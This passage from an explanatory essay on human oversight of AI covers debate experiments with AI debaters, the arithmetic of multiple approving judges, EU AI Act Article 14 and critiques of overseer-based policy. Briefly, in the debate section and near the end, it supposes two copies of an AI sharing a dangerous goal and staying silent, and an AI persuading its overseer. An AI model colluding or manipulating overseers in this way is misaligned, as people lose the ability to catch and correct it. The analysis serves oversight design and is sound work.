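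Two newer experiments tested human judges who might begin with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true, such as claims about how well homemade masks work compared with surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

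Carro and colleagues asked people about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters and the single adviser were versions of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Experiment | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
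|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, judges became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing one adviser. Debate was particularly good at helping judges keep correct answers. In Rahman's experiment, judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 9 percent of debates, compared with 23 percent of sessions with a single adviser. The sceptics also improved after debates, but not significantly more than after hearing one adviser.

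The comparison in Carro's experiment is less secure. The debate judges started about 10 points lower than the people who heard one adviser, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was about 9 points higher, but with fewer than 100 judges in each group, chance could easily produce that difference.

The comparison with single advisers may also have made debate look better than it would in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an adviser assigned an answer may have to defend one it would not endorse. If it could choose its answer, it would usually be right more than half the time.

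Rahman's results can be used to estimate how much this matters. After hearing the single adviser, judges gave the correct answer about 84 percent of the time if the adviser was right and 37 percent of the time if it was wrong. If an adviser is right a share *q* of the time, and judges respond to it in the same way, their expected accuracy is

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

Judges with an adviser match the 70 percent accuracy of the debate judges when *q*, the share of the time the adviser is right, is about 0.70. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, the judges would be right about 79 percent of the time, so replacing the adviser with a debate would make them less accurate. Debate is therefore most useful when the overseer has little reason to trust the adviser.

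Judges were also less overconfident after a debate. Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.231 for judges who heard a debate and 0.335 for those who heard a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent. Some judges may not have meant their confidence ratings as exact probabilities, but the difference between the two groups is still large.

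Confidence was only a rough guide to whether a verdict was correct, even after a debate. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that people gave with at least 85 percent confidence, 75 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all verdicts. An organisation that used this rule would have to discard nearly three quarters of its verdicts.

Human judges who have read a debate still make too many mistakes for their verdict alone to justify approving a dangerous request. The opposing AI may be more useful for finding weak points that the overseer can check herself, but it must also report them. Two copies of the same AI could overlook the same error, and if both had the same dangerous goal, neither would have a reason to warn her.

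### Adding more judges

An organisation can also require several people to approve a request. Suppose three judges each approve 10 percent of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three approve the same bad request is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. But some arguments may work on everyone. If half of each judge's failures come from such arguments, all three fail together at least 5 percent of the time. The remaining failures add almost nothing, so the total is about 5 percent, roughly 50 times the figure for independent judges. Adding a hundred more judges would not bring it below 5 percent.

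Requiring everyone's approval also blocks more good requests. The last column of the table assumes that each judge independently rejects 10 percent of them.

| Approval needed from | Bad requests approved if mistakes are independent | Bad requests approved if half of failures are shared | Good requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three judges | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
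| All three judges | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% |

With shared failures, requiring all three to approve is hardly safer than requiring two, but it blocks nearly ten times as many good requests.

Real failures probably cluster around particular messages. In the hospital phishing trial, far more employees fell for the email about vacation policy than for the one about an Outlook password, so a second employee reading the vacation email would have been poor protection against the first one's mistake.

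Carro and colleagues tested whether combining human judges' answers improves accuracy. After reading debates, individual judges were right 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for a majority vote and 65.3 percent for a vote weighted by confidence. If three judges were each right 61.3 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 67 percent of the time. Simple voting may have gained less because the same arguments fooled several judges at once, though there were too few groups to rule out chance.

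Discussion didn't help either. Groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Having judges vote separately takes less time and prevents one persuasive judge from spreading a mistake to the rest.

Judges who do different jobs are less likely to make the same mistake than judges who all read the same argument. For example, one might assess a payment request, a second might phone the supplier on a number from the company's own records, and a third might compare the amount with the contract without seeing the request. A message that persuaded the first judge would not change what the other two found.

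### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers to reduce the risks of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many systems used in education, credit scoring and criminal justice. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, reject its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls *automation bias*.

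These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

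Being aware of a bias is a weak defence by itself. General warnings about AI have sometimes reduced persuasion and sometimes had no detectable effect, and a person who knows that she may rely too much on a system still doesn't know which of its outputs to reject. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that developers will treat the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias as a requirement to issue a notice. They argue for a stricter reading, in which developers must take measures that reduce the bias, because the article requires effective oversight.

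Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act is wrong to place the explicit duty to address automation bias only on the developer. The developer controls the screen design and the instructions, but the organisation using the system decides how tired, rushed and well trained its overseers are. The Act requires that organisation to choose competent overseers and support them, but this requirement doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the organisation should have to address the bias as far as it controls the causes.

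Enforcement would be difficult because a court usually can't tell from a single case whether a person who approved a bad recommendation relied on it too much or made an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the working conditions and records, including whether overseers approved decisions too quickly to have read them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily address such requirements.

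Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but expect regulators to find it too expensive to require for every system. A regulator could still require it where a mistake would do the most harm.

Article 14 has one stronger rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches, both will wrongly confirm 1 percent of them if their mistakes are independent, but about 5 percent if half their mistakes are shared. Shared mistakes seem likely when both people compare the same two similar faces. The rule does not apply to policing, migration,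 border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Green has a more basic objection to laws that rely on overseers. He reviewed 41 policy documents, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made entirely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight. He concludes that people generally can't provide the protection these policies promise. For example, London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

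He also argues that such policies can make things worse by making a flawed system seem safe to use, while leaving the overseer to take the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. The officers should have checked the match, but senior officials had chosen to give them a system that the chief himself had said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

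Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm, and submit its case for public approval. This puts responsibility on people who can change the system, but it delays useful tools and depends on the public or its representatives understanding the evidence.

### When overseers reject good advice

Rules that protect overseers from persuasion can also make them too suspicious. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that developers might comply with Article 14 by designing systems that encourage people to reject outputs. The developer would avoid blame for automation bias, but rejecting good recommendations would harm the organisation using the system and the people affected by its decisions.

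Overseers already reject good advice in some settings. Green cites studies in which people were typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in jail. The judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

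Oversight can therefore reduce accuracy even when it catches many errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An overseer rejects 5 of the 10 bad ones, but also 9 of the 90 good ones. The final decisions are right 86 times instead of 90. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she should have accepted everything. But if accepting a bad recommendation does 10 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, her rejections reduce the total harm from 100 units to 59.

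The best argument for human discretion is that people can notice things that rules and algorithms don't take into account. A system that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date doesn't weigh that risk against the defendant's need to care for a sick child. Discretion sometimes corrects ordinary errors too. Green mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening system's mistakes.

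Allowing discretion doesn't ensure that people will use it well. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the software. Green objects that such software has a purpose only if it can change decisions, in which case it has to be good enough to justify its influence.

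Green suggests deciding how much discretion to allow people by asking how much individual judgement a decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the task is a simple prediction and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, frequent human intervention may do more harm than good. If the decision involves conflicting goals and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. For cases between these two, he would leave the decision to people unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them.

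An organisation can allow some exceptions to its agreed criteria without leaving the decision to an overseer whom the AI may have persuaded. She could write down her reasons and ask a colleague who had not spoken to the AI to approve the exception. Some agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, though Green says researchers still need to test whether this improves decisions. The same requirement should apply when she wants to reject a recommendation that meets the criteria, since otherwise refusing would always be easier.
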